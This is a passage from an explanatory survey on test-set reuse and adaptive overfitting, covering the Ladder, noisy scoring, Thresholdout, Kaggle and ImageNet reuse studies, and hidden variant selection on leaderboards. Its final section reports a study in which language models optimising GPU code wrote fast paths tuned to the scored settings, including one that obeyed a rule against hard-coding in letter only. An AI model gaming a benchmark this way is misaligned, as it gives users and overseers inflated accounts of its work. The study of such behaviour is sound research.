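Allouah and Duchi found evidence that withholding scores is not enough without a margin. In their router attack on HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw only new records. Requiring each record to improve by more than 0.5 percentage points cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8.4%. But larger margins can hide real progress, which makes the published best score less accurate.

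The same margin was much less effective when the attacker saw a separate score for each task. A submission then counted as an improvement if it beat all earlier ones by more than 0.5 points under at least one weighting of the tasks, and 66.8% of trials still produced a false winner.

The difference arises because the proof of the Ladder's guarantee depends on improvements being rare. Suppose three models are tested on two tasks, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.9 for the first model, 0.4 and 0.4 for the second, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the third. The third is no better than the first on average, but it is the best choice for someone who cares only about the second task. Each new model can therefore improve the leaderboard for some users. The possible number of such improvements grows exponentially with the number of tasks if users may weight the tasks however they like, but only in proportion to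 the number of tasks if they can compare models on just one task at a time.

For a fixed number of tasks, the test data needed for a given accuracy still grows only with log k. Once the number of tasks is of order log k, the requirement grows with √k, as it does when the organiser estimates every submission's accuracy. Allouah and Duchi's Frontier Ladder achieves the log k rate by keeping a set of noisy task scores and adding a new submission only if it improves on that set under some allowed weighting. The organiser has to consider all the allowed weightings, not just the one a user requests, because a submission that brings no improvement under that weighting may be the best under the next one.

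### Use in live competitions

There is little evidence that organisers have used the Ladder in live competitions, and most of it comes from biomedicine. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) introduces variants that replace the measured score with a bootstrap estimate, computed from test items redrawn at random with replacement. Hardt notes that the resampling in effect adds noise, which can help, but that these variants have no better theoretical guarantee than the original Ladder.

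One of them, Ladderboot, was used in the IDG-DREAM Drug Kinase Challenge, where teams predicted how strongly drug compounds bind to kinases, a family of enzymes. According to *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors*, the organisers applied a modified version in a round that allowed one submission a day for 60 days. In the two main rounds, they returned scores directly but limited teams to three submissions in the first and two in the second. Sage Bionetworks' *Sage-Bionetworks/challengescoring* (2020) provides a simplified version of a related variant, BootLadderBoot, that other organisers can use.

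*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, reports that Kaggle still relies on its private leaderboard. The private leaderboard protects the final ranking without withholding any feedback during the contest, so Kaggle may have had little reason to adopt the Ladder.

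## Adding noise so that a test set can be reused

The Ladder protects a test set by withholding most scores. An organiser can instead answer every request and add random noise to each score. Enough noise hides the effect of any single label, which is what differential privacy requires. The same noise also stops a developer from overfitting to the test set as a whole.

### Why hiding one record protects the whole set

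Suppose a developer submits many variants, studies the noisy scores and settles on a final model. If the whole series of scores satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, replacing one test item with another from the same source changes the probability of each possible final model by at most a factor of e^ε. This holds however the developer uses the scores, because further processing of the published scores cannot weaken the guarantee. If the original item had been replaced before scoring began, it would not have influenced any score, so it would be a fresh case for the final model. The model's chance of being right on an item in the test set is therefore at most e^ε times its chance on a fresh one.

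The same argument applies to every item, so the expected accuracy on the test set is at most e^ε times the expected true accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and a true accuracy of 80%, the expected test accuracy is at most 81.6%.

Some experts already knew this result about averages, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that large errors are also improbable. For any model chosen in advance, only a few possible test sets would make its score badly misleading. Learning which model the developer chose multiplies the probability of each test set by some factor. By Bayes' rule, learning that test set would multiply the probability of the developer's choice by the same factor. Differential privacy keeps this factor close to 1 for most test sets, so the misleading ones remain improbable.

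*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple version of the result. If the scores together satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε, the final model's accuracy on n test items exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more with probability at most 3·exp(−ε²n). This bound holds for any strategy the developer uses. For 1,000 items and ε = 0.064, the probability is at most 5%.

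### How much noise 1,000 items need

Changing one label changes the accuracy on 1,000 items by 0.001, whatever the other labels are. To give one score differential privacy with parameter ε₀, the organiser can therefore add Laplace noise of scale 0.001/ε₀, which has a standard deviation of 0.0014/ε₀. Fitting the noise to the dataset, as Hamman and colleagues did for fairness queries, would not help here because the change is the same for every dataset of this size.

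Each further score uses up more privacy. Under simple composition, the parameters add up, so k scores that share a total of ε = 1 get 1/k each. Advanced composition uses the fact that the privacy losses of separate answers partly cancel. If each of k scores has parameter ε₀, the total is

ε = √(2k·ln(1/δ))·ε₀ + k·ε₀·(e^ε₀ − 1),

with a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The noise per score then grows roughly with √k instead of k. For a total of ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, advanced composition needs less noise from 30 scores onwards.

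The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in percentage points. The last two columns estimate how well the boosting attack with weighted votes would score on 1,000 binary labels, using the smaller of the two noise levels:

| Scores released | Noise, simple composition | Noise, advanced composition | Attack with exact scores | Attack with noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 54% | 53% |
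| 100 | 14 | 7.7 | 62% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 141 | 24 | 84% | 53% |

The noise makes the attack harder, but it also makes real improvements harder to detect. Suppose one model is a percentage point better than another on the test set. If the organiser plans to release three scores, the noise reverses the models' order about 5% of the time. This rises to 28% with 10 scores and 45% with 100, close to the 50% expected by chance.

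A total ε of 1 is a common standard for privacy, but the theorem about overfitting requires ε to be as small as the error the organiser will accept. For the 6.4-point guarantee above, the noise would have to be about 16 times larger than at ε = 1. Even if the organiser released only two scores, that much noise would reverse the order of scores one point apart 42% of the time.

A larger test set needs much less noise, because the noise is inversely proportional to the number of items. With 100,000 items, 100 scores and a total ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.08 percentage points.

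### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduce in their paper on holdout reuse, saves privacy by consulting the hidden test set only when it disagrees with the training data. (They call the hidden test set the holdout.) The developer may do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through this procedure:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, then adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
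2. For each submitted model, the organiser computes the accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
3. The organiser adds fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two accuracies exceeds it.
4. If it does not, the organiser returns the training accuracy.
5. If it does, the organiser returns the holdout accuracy with noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and redraws the noise from step 1.
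6. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser stops answering.

Here is an invented example with T = 0.04, σ = 0.005 and a budget of 2:

| Query | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.810 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.804 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.809 | 0 |

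The first model does about as well on the holdout as on the training data, so the developer gets back the training accuracy, which they could have calculated themselves, and learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree. The second model has overfitted the training data, and the developer receives a noisy correction. The third model's gap is below 0.04, but the noise happens to lower the threshold to 0.031, so this query uses up the rest of the budget and a fourth would get no answer.

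The total privacy loss is at most 2B/(σn), no matter how many queries find agreement. In the example, that is 0.8 for a holdout of 1,000 items and 0.08 for 10,000. The fresh noise in step 3 is essential because without it, Thresholdout would resemble the flawed method described earlier, which compared any number of statistics with a single noisy threshold.

Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in the holdout size n, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n². But the constants in the proof are so large that, for 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 overfitting queries, an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 69 million holdout items. An organiser who used a fresh test set for every query would need only 2.1 million in total.

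The same paper describes SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout without adding noise and stops after a set number of "yes" answers. Its proof works by counting the possible sequences of answers, a technique Blum and Hardt also used for the Ladder.

### The comparison set

Thresholdout needs a second estimate of each model's accuracy. A competition organiser can calculate one from the training data, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have the owner's training data and must find a substitute.

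Dwork and colleagues remark that the guarantee holds for any source of estimates. An auditor could therefore set aside some of their own data as a comparison set, at the cost of a smaller holdout. They could also ask the owner to state the expected accuracy of each variant and correct it only if it is wrong. (This second arrangement is an inference from the remark, not something they tested.)

A poor comparison set uses up the budget quickly. Suppose a model scores 90% on scans from the owner's hospital and 84% on the auditor's scans from other hospitals. With a threshold of four points, this six-point gap would trigger a correction for nearly every variant, even if the owner had never overfitted to the auditor's data. If the auditor's comparison set is secret too, its exact scores leak information in the usual way. The developer can then overfit to it, which opens a gap with the holdout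 and uses up more budget.

A one-sided version uses up budget only when the estimate is too high. It suits an auditor who mainly wants to catch exaggerated claims, but it doesn't correct estimates that are too low.

### An experiment on meaningless data

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random binary label, which they split equally into a training set and a holdout. The labels were independent of the attributes, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

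Their simulated analyst followed a common procedure. The analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets and kept the attribute if both correlations had the same sign and were at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then picked the remaining attributes with the largest training correlations and combined them in a simple vote.

With 500 attributes, the classifier averaged over 63% on both the training set and the holdout across 100 runs, but 50% on fresh data. The analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes, so the holdout score was not independent confirmation. About 5% of random attributes, or roughly 500 of the 10,000, pass both checks by chance. Those that pass have an average holdout correlation of about 1.5 standard deviations in the chosen direction, and combining 500 such votes gives an accuracy of 63% on the holdout. This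 is the boosting attack with attributes in place of random submissions, except that the analyst did it unintentionally.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01. The analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, they shifted 20 attributes slightly toward the label, making an accuracy of about 61% possible. Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

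The Thresholdout experiment used Gaussian noise and smaller parameters than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The experiment shows that Thresholdout can stop an ordinary analyst from overfitting to a holdout set of 10,000 records, but not that it would stop someone who had designed an attack against it.

### How wide the guaranteed intervals are

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, tried to make the guarantees useful at realistic dataset sizes. They combined the best available proof techniques for Gaussian noise and compared the result with sample splitting, where each query is answered from a separate part of the data. Even the improved guarantees beat sample splitting only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large.

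The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, that holds for all answers at once with 95% confidence on a test set of 1,000 items. The last column comes from their theorem, with the noise level that gives the smallest margin:

| Queries | Exact scores, all queries chosen in advance | Separate part of the test set for each query | Gaussian noise, any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.3 | ±4.3 | ±22 |
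| 10 | ±5.5 | ±17 | ±34 |
| 100 | ±6.4 | ±64 | ±58 |

A margin of 22 points for a single query is useless, and neither method guarantees anything useful for 100 queries. At this size and confidence level, the theorem cannot give a margin below 10 points, however few queries the developer makes. One reason is that the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which gives wide margins at high confidence levels.

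Better mathematics could solve only part of the problem. Rogers and colleagues designed an attack on 5,000 records, and the typical error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their upper limit for Gaussian noise, even after 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the gap between the attack and the limit was much larger and grew with the number of queries. Thresholdout may therefore be much safer than anyone has proved, or a better attack may exist.

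Their own solution, Guess and Check, avoids planning for the worst case. It splits the data in two, uses one part to guess both an answer and a margin of error, and checks the guess against the other part. The analyst receives the guess if it passes. Otherwise, the analyst receives a rounded answer from the second part, and later checks become stricter. As with the Ladder, the proof counts the possible series of answers, so the checks become only slightly stricter for an analyst who rarely overfits.

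In experiments, Guess and Check beat sample splitting with about 2,000 records or more, and it answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best guarantee for Gaussian noise alone allowed. With 30,000 records and 40,000 queries, only four checks failed, and the guaranteed margins were nearly always at most twice the actual error. But only about 200 of those queries depended on earlier answers, so a developer who adapts every submission would probably see more checks fail.

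### When the noise is too small

Dinur and Nissim's 2003 result on counting questions, which also underlies the fairness leaks, shows how much noise is too little to protect n secret bits. According to *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), if the noise in each answer is well below √n, on the order of n·log n random questions are enough to break any reasonable notion of privacy. For 1,000 test labels, √n is about 32 items, or 3.2 percentage points of accuracy.

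The square root again reflects how widely random scores vary. If two possible label lists differ in 100 places, a random submission typically gets about 10 more answers right under one than under the other. Noise of at most three items can't hide such differences over many submissions, so only lists close to the true one remain consistent with the noisy answers. A linear program can quickly find the values that fit those answers best.

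*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports such an attack on Diffix, a system that adds noise to the answers to database queries. The noise had a standard deviation of 4. The researchers chose subsets random enough for the attack, and their linear program recovered the data perfectly in all four ranges of records they targeted.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that Dinur and Nissim assumed noise with a strict upper limit, and that their theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The number of queries also matters. The noise of 1.4 points in the first table is below 3.2 points, but it protects a test set that releases only ten scores, because an attack with n·log n questions would need several thousand.

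### The limit near n² queries

If an organiser adds independent noise to each score, they can accurately answer roughly n² adaptive queries for a fixed acceptable error, ignoring logarithmic factors. With exact scores the limit is only about n, because after that many queries a developer can reconstruct the data and exploit it with one more. If the developer chooses every query in advance, exact scores remain accurate for a number of queries exponential in n.

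In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for much more than n³ adaptive queries. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a technique for catching film pirates. A company gives each customer a copy of a film with a different pattern of watermarks, and some customers mix their copies to hide where the pirated version came from. The code chooses the patterns so that the company can identify at least one of those customers.

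In the proof, the test items are the pirates and each query is a watermark. Encryption lets the organiser see a query's values only on the items in the test set, and an accurate answer has to reflect those values. After about n² queries, the code identifies one test item. The attacker leaves that item out of later queries and starts again, so finding nearly all n items takes about n³ queries. Once the attacker knows the test set, they can easily construct a query whose average on it is far from the query's true value.

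Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n² queries, which matches what noise can achieve. Their code works like a company that releases a television series one episode at a time and cancels a pirate's subscription as soon as it identifies them. The attacker likewise removes each test item once it is identified, instead of starting again, so about n² queries find nearly all of them.

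Both results assume that secure encryption is possible and that the items are complex enough. If there were only a few kinds of item, the test set would contain all of them in roughly the right proportions. Slow methods can answer exponentially many queries, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Even unlimited computing time doesn't help when the number of attributes is on the order of n².

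The attacker in these proofs also knows exactly which population the test items come from, which a real developer would not. But later work found the same limit of about n² when someone other than the attacker chooses the population, according to *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026).

In practice, the noise becomes a problem long before n² queries. The Ladder avoids the limit by estimating only the best score so far.

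### Theoretical advances in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, nearly settled how much data adaptive queries require. To answer k queries with an error of at most α, the standard noise method needs on the order of √k/α² items. The new method needs

√k/α + 1/α²,

apart from logarithmic factors, and nearly matches the known lower bound. For 10,000 queries and an error of one percentage point, the old formula gives a million items and the new one 20,000. Even a single query needs about 1/α² items, so the first 1/α² adaptive queries now cost hardly more data than one. The researchers verified their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

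The old method is resource-intensive because it keeps the average on the test set trustworthy for every query. Gribelyuk and colleagues instead let the organiser weight the items unequally. They prove that some set of nearly equal weights gives accurate answers to all the queries the developer will ask, although the organiser doesn't know these weights in advance.

To find suitable weights, the organiser divides the items into a chain of blocks. The first block answers each query with a weighted average plus noise, and the organiser privately compares every block's average with that of the next. If two averages differ by too much, the organiser adjusts the blocks' weights to bring the averages closer. Each adjustment makes measurable progress towards the unknown good weights, which limits the number of adjustments. Adjustments become rarer further up the chain, so the last block, whose weights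 stay equal, can have very strong privacy with little downside.

The theorem doesn't give the power of the logarithm or the constants, so an organiser can't yet use it to choose the size of a test set. Thresholdout's requirement of 69 million items shows how much such factors can matter.

Cohen and colleagues asked whether the organiser needs random noise. They proved that an attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat any method without randomness after on the order of n·log n queries. The attacker simulates the method on every possible test set and looks for a query that would get many different answers across them. Each answer rules out a constant fraction of the test sets. (The researchers obtained the proof of the final, more general version with ChatGPT.) Against attackers with realistic computing power, the organiser can extract a few random bits from the test data and stretch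 them with a cryptographic generator, which restores the limit of about n² queries.

These guarantees assume that the test items are independent. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) studies correlated data, which a test set might contain if it includes several scans from each patient. Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as a limit of about n queries under natural conditions, even with random noise.

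The test set can also be smaller if the queries fall into few rounds of adaptivity. Queries belong to the same round if none depends on another's answer. Dwork and colleagues gave an efficient method that needs on the order of r·log k/α² items for k queries in r rounds, even if the organiser doesn't know where each round begins. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) shows how to bound r by examining the analysis code before it runs. The boosting attack has only two rounds, so an organiser could defeat it by scoring the random lists on one half of the test set and the final vote on the other.

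## Test-set reuse in real competitions, leaderboards and AI search

Most developers don't try to attack a test set, but their submissions are still adaptive, so in the worst case they could inflate a score as much as a boosting attack does. Several large studies have found that ordinary reuse by human developers usually inflates scores very little.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's two leaderboards provide a natural experiment. If repeated submissions inflate public scores, those scores should end up higher than the private ones, which entrants don't see until the competition ends.

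Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made this comparison for 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Organisers scored 34 by accuracy, 40 by AUC and the rest by log loss or by how highly an entry ranked the right answers.

For each accuracy competition, the researchers plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If inflation were widespread, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy levelled off. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed that its public and private parts were not comparable random samples.

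Inflation should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the researchers also examined the top 10% separately. These are the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions:

| Competition | Submissions | Public test items | Private test items | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Scores about equal |
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public about 1 point higher |
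| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private about 1 point higher |
| Cdiscount image classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Scores about equal |

In the speech competition, entrants made more than seven submissions for every public test item, enough for one person to have recovered every public label. But the submissions came from many separate teams, each of which learned mainly from its own scores, and the best of these teams did slightly better on the private part than on the public part.

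The Allstate competition looks more like inflation. At an accuracy of about 55%, a random split of this size would typically separate the public and private scores by only 0.24 points, so a one-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Picking the top 10% by public score also favours lucky submissions, but that explains only a few tenths of a point.

A formal test gave similar results. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance in most of the four competitions. They were most common in the top 10%, less common among all submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, the order adaptation would produce. However, on test sets this large, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The test also treats each submission as if it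 had its own random split, but all submissions in a competition share one split, so chance affects similar models in similar ways.

Five accuracy competitions had unusually large average gaps, and all five had design problems. One was the competition with the faulty split. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 items. From these results, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum test-set size. They conclude that inflation among the best submissions is typically below one percentage point.

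When many teams have almost the same public score, random noise can reorder them on the private leaderboard even if nobody has overfitted. Entrants mostly notice changes in rank, which may explain the many complaints about inflated scores on Kaggle's forums.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting submissions makes results more reliable. They couldn't test this with their data, because Kaggle limited submissions in the competitions they studied. They also had no scores for individual test items, so they couldn't calculate error bars for the competitions scored by AUC or log loss.

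Later sources broadly agree with them. *Kaggle Chronicles* finds that public and private scores generally move together, but with considerable variance. *MLE-bench* (2024) describes a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions. It reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, so its developers compare agents with the private one. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a check on a search engine leaderboard. The system that ranked first on 5,793 public queries averaged third or fourth on private queries, depending on the measure. But there were only 45 private queries, and the system's rank varied widely when the researchers resampled them, so this is weak evidence of inflation.

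### New test sets for old benchmarks

A Kaggle competition ends after a few months, but by 2019 researchers had used the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade, with no limit on how often they could score a model on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original procedure, drawing images from the same sources and giving people the original labelling instructions.

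Every model did worse on the new images. These are the results for a strong and a weak model on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best neural network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best neural network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

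A drop like this can happen because developers adapted their models to the old test set, because the new images are harder, or because the sample is unusual by chance. Chance has little effect here, because 10,000 images are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

To separate the other two causes, the researchers compared models of different quality. Newer models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If adaptation were the cause, they should have lost the most, because they come from a longer series of adjustments to fit the same test set and their old scores would have been the most inflated. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The order of the models hardly changed.

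The figure of 1.7 is partly due to the best models having less room to improve on the old images than on the new ones. A probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a distance on the normal curve, reduces this effect. On that scale, the gain from the weaker to the stronger of the two CIFAR-10 models in the table is almost the same on the old and new images, so there is still no sign that progress on the old images was illusory.

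Harder images are therefore the more likely explanation. The researchers had asked crowd workers to pick out the images that belonged to a given class, and recorded how often each image was chosen. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test set when they built the new one from the images chosen most often, and 12 points lower when they matched the original's selection rates. All the images in both new versions had correct labels.

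The study cannot rule out that adaptation inflated every model's score by the same amount, because this would leave the order and the slope unchanged. Ruling it out would require images randomly set aside from the original collection.

### Why ordinary reuse does so little damage

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that developers' models are too similar for developers to gain much from chance differences in test scores. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

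Similar models tend to get the same images right and wrong. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average of the 66 models. If their mistakes were independent, their scores on ImageNet's 50,000 test images would typically differ by 0.27 points. If they are both right or both wrong on 85% of images, the typical difference is 0.17 points, so choosing the higher score gains less from luck.

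If models are chosen in advance, the standard bound allows about 257,000 of them to be tested on ImageNet before the chance that any measured accuracy is off by a percentage point reaches 5%. By accounting for the observed similarity between models, Mania and colleagues raised that limit about fourfold. They also ran an automated search for neural network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty designs from the search agreed on 97.5% of images on average, compared with about 94% expected if equally accurate models made mistakes independently.

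Their guarantee for adaptive submissions is harder to apply because it depends on the similarity of all the models a developer might have submitted after any possible series of scores. Nobody can check this from the submitted models alone. Similarity also doesn't prevent label recovery. Two submissions that differ in a single answer are nearly identical, yet subtracting one score from the other can reveal the correct label for that item.

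Having many classes may also protect a test set, since attacks then gain accuracy more slowly. When Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet using only a good model's predicted probabilities, they gained 0.4 points from 5,200 submissions. Concentrating on the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident raised this to 1.4 points, and they reached 3 points only by also restricting each answer to the model's top two guesses. A well-meaning developer is unlikely to do all of this by accident. But this explanation does not apply to the 40 Kaggle competitions scored by AUC, a third of the total, because their labels were binary.

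Developers may also be following something like the Ladder without knowing it. If they build only on models that beat their previous best and ignore the details of every other score, their submissions depend on much less information about the test set. Blum and Hardt proposed this explanation when they introduced the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that developers normally submit only models that a standard training method has fitted well to the training data, which excludes the strange models an attack would use.

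Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations apply together. All of them describe habits and circumstances that could change.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

Scores can also rise without any adaptation. If a developer prepares 27 variants, tests them all and publishes only the best score, that score will usually be inflated by chance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. The operators let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

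In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Some of the gain from testing variants can be real, because one of ten different models may truly be the best. To check the effect of luck, the researchers submitted several private variants to the real leaderboard and found that a provider could gain an advantage even when the variants were identical or nearly so.

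Arena has no fixed test set with hidden labels, but the same kind of selection can occur on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,000 items. Each score has a standard deviation of 1.26 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about two standard deviations above the true accuracy, or 82.5%. If the scores have a correlation ρ, part of the chance error is common to all variants, and the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The highest score then averages 81.7% for ρ = 0.56 and 80.9% for ρ = 0.86.

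### When 27 variants count as 5 to 19 tries

An outsider who sees a published score usually doesn't know how many variants the developer tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. They test whether the developer's lead over one fixed competitor could have arisen even if none of its variants were truly better.

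Without hidden variants, a lead has to be at least 1.645 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 27 variants, the threshold depends on how closely their scores are correlated. Yang and Chen translate each threshold into the number of independent tries that would require the same lead:

| Correlation between variants' scores | Lead required, in standard errors | Equivalent independent tries |
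|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |

At a correlation of 1, all the variants would have the same luck and would count as one try. The figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between each variant's score and the competitor's. Comparing all the variants with the same competitor also correlates their leads, because a bad result for the competitor increases every lead at once. Even if all the models' scores were independent, the leads would have a correlation of 0.5.

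The correlations in the table are illustrations, partly based on families of public models. A real family is hard to place in the table, because models that give similar answers don't always have closely correlated scores. When Yang and Chen pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, the correlation for five variants of Qwen2.5, a small open model, was 0.90. It was only 0.46 on the equal-weight average of the two benchmarks' scores, which is how many leaderboards combine benchmarks.

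The smaller benchmark, GSM8K, caused the difference. It has 1,319 maths questions, while MMLU has 14,042 questions on many subjects, so a model's GSM8K score depends much more on luck. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants' answers were much less alike on GSM8K than on MMLU.

The result also depends on what a fresh test set would contain. When Yang and Chen assumed that it might cover different MMLU subjects, rather than different questions on the same subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92.

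They then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks with a total of 28,659 questions. Its first version yielded 394 claims that one model was better than the next model from another provider. **Only three of these leads were large enough, compared with the sampling error, to pass the ordinary test, even before any correction for hidden variants.** The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the test requires. For the top-ranked model, one standard error was 0.4 percentage points, so a typical pair with the same error would be less than 0.1 points apart. Hundreds of models scored within a narrow range, and the benchmarks had too few questions to separate neighbours.

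A higher-ranked model whose lead fails this test may still be better, but the scores don't establish it. Of the three leads that passed, the first-placed model's was 2.61 standard errors. It still passes with 13 hidden variants if their scores have a correlation of 0.42, and with 17 if the correlation is 0.56. With 27, the correlation must be at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allow for uncertainty in their own estimates. The second-placed model's lead, at 3.26 standard errors, would pass with 27 variants even if they were independent. The third-placed model's lead fails with as few as three.

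The figure of 27 variants comes from Arena, and no evidence links it to this leaderboard. Yang and Chen also assume that the developer fixed the list of variants before receiving any benchmark scores. If a developer creates new variants in response to scores, as an automated search does, Yang and Chen's guarantee no longer applies.

### AI models that search for a higher score

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested such a search. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to speed up small programs that run on a graphics chip, in 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. In each round, the model received the current best program and detailed results, then wrote a new version. An automated harness ran the new version in several settings, usually three, such as different input sizes. If it scored higher, it replaced the old one. After 10 to 15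 rounds, Gallego measured the final program in a setting held out from the search.

Of 65 runs, 53 produced a speed-up of at least 5% in the measured settings. In 16 of those 53, the final program was less than 5% faster than the original in the held-out setting, or gave wrong answers there. Gallego sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Cases | Example | Speed in measured settings | Speed in held-out setting |
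|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program is tuned for the measured settings | 9 | A Fourier transform has a fast path for one size and a very slow one for others | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| The program is wrong outside the measured settings | 2 | A cryptographic program contains an incorrect constant | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| The method suits only the measured data | 3 | A program relies on evenly distributed inputs | 6.87× | 1.02× |
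| The hardware leaves no room for improvement | 2 | A wave simulation already runs at 97% of the chip's limit | 1.26× | 1.00× |

The last two failures are harmless, so 14 of the 53 gains involved some form of overfitting. Another 37 carried over to the held-out setting, and some of those were large.

Many of the models wrote a fast path for the case they knew would be scored, though nobody had told them to game the score. GPT-5.5 explained one such choice by writing "since the benchmark sizes are already known". On another task, the instructions forbade hard-coding the value of a setting. Claude complied literally by having the program read the value when it ran, but then added a fast path for the measured value. The final version was 8.14 times as fast in the measured settings and 10% slower in the held-out one.

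Reading the code would not have caught every case. In one, Claude rewrote a multiplication routine, which made the program 2.1 times as fast when it used the routine three times. In the held-out setting, the program used the routine fifteen times, which overloaded the chip's fast memory and slowed the program to a third of its original speed.

Some programs passed the held-out test because of a leak. The instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and four final programs contained a special code path for it. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the disclosure. The special paths that depended on the disclosure disappeared when it was removed. Most programs still passed, but one of GPT-5.5's went from 2.3 times the original speed to 0.68 times.

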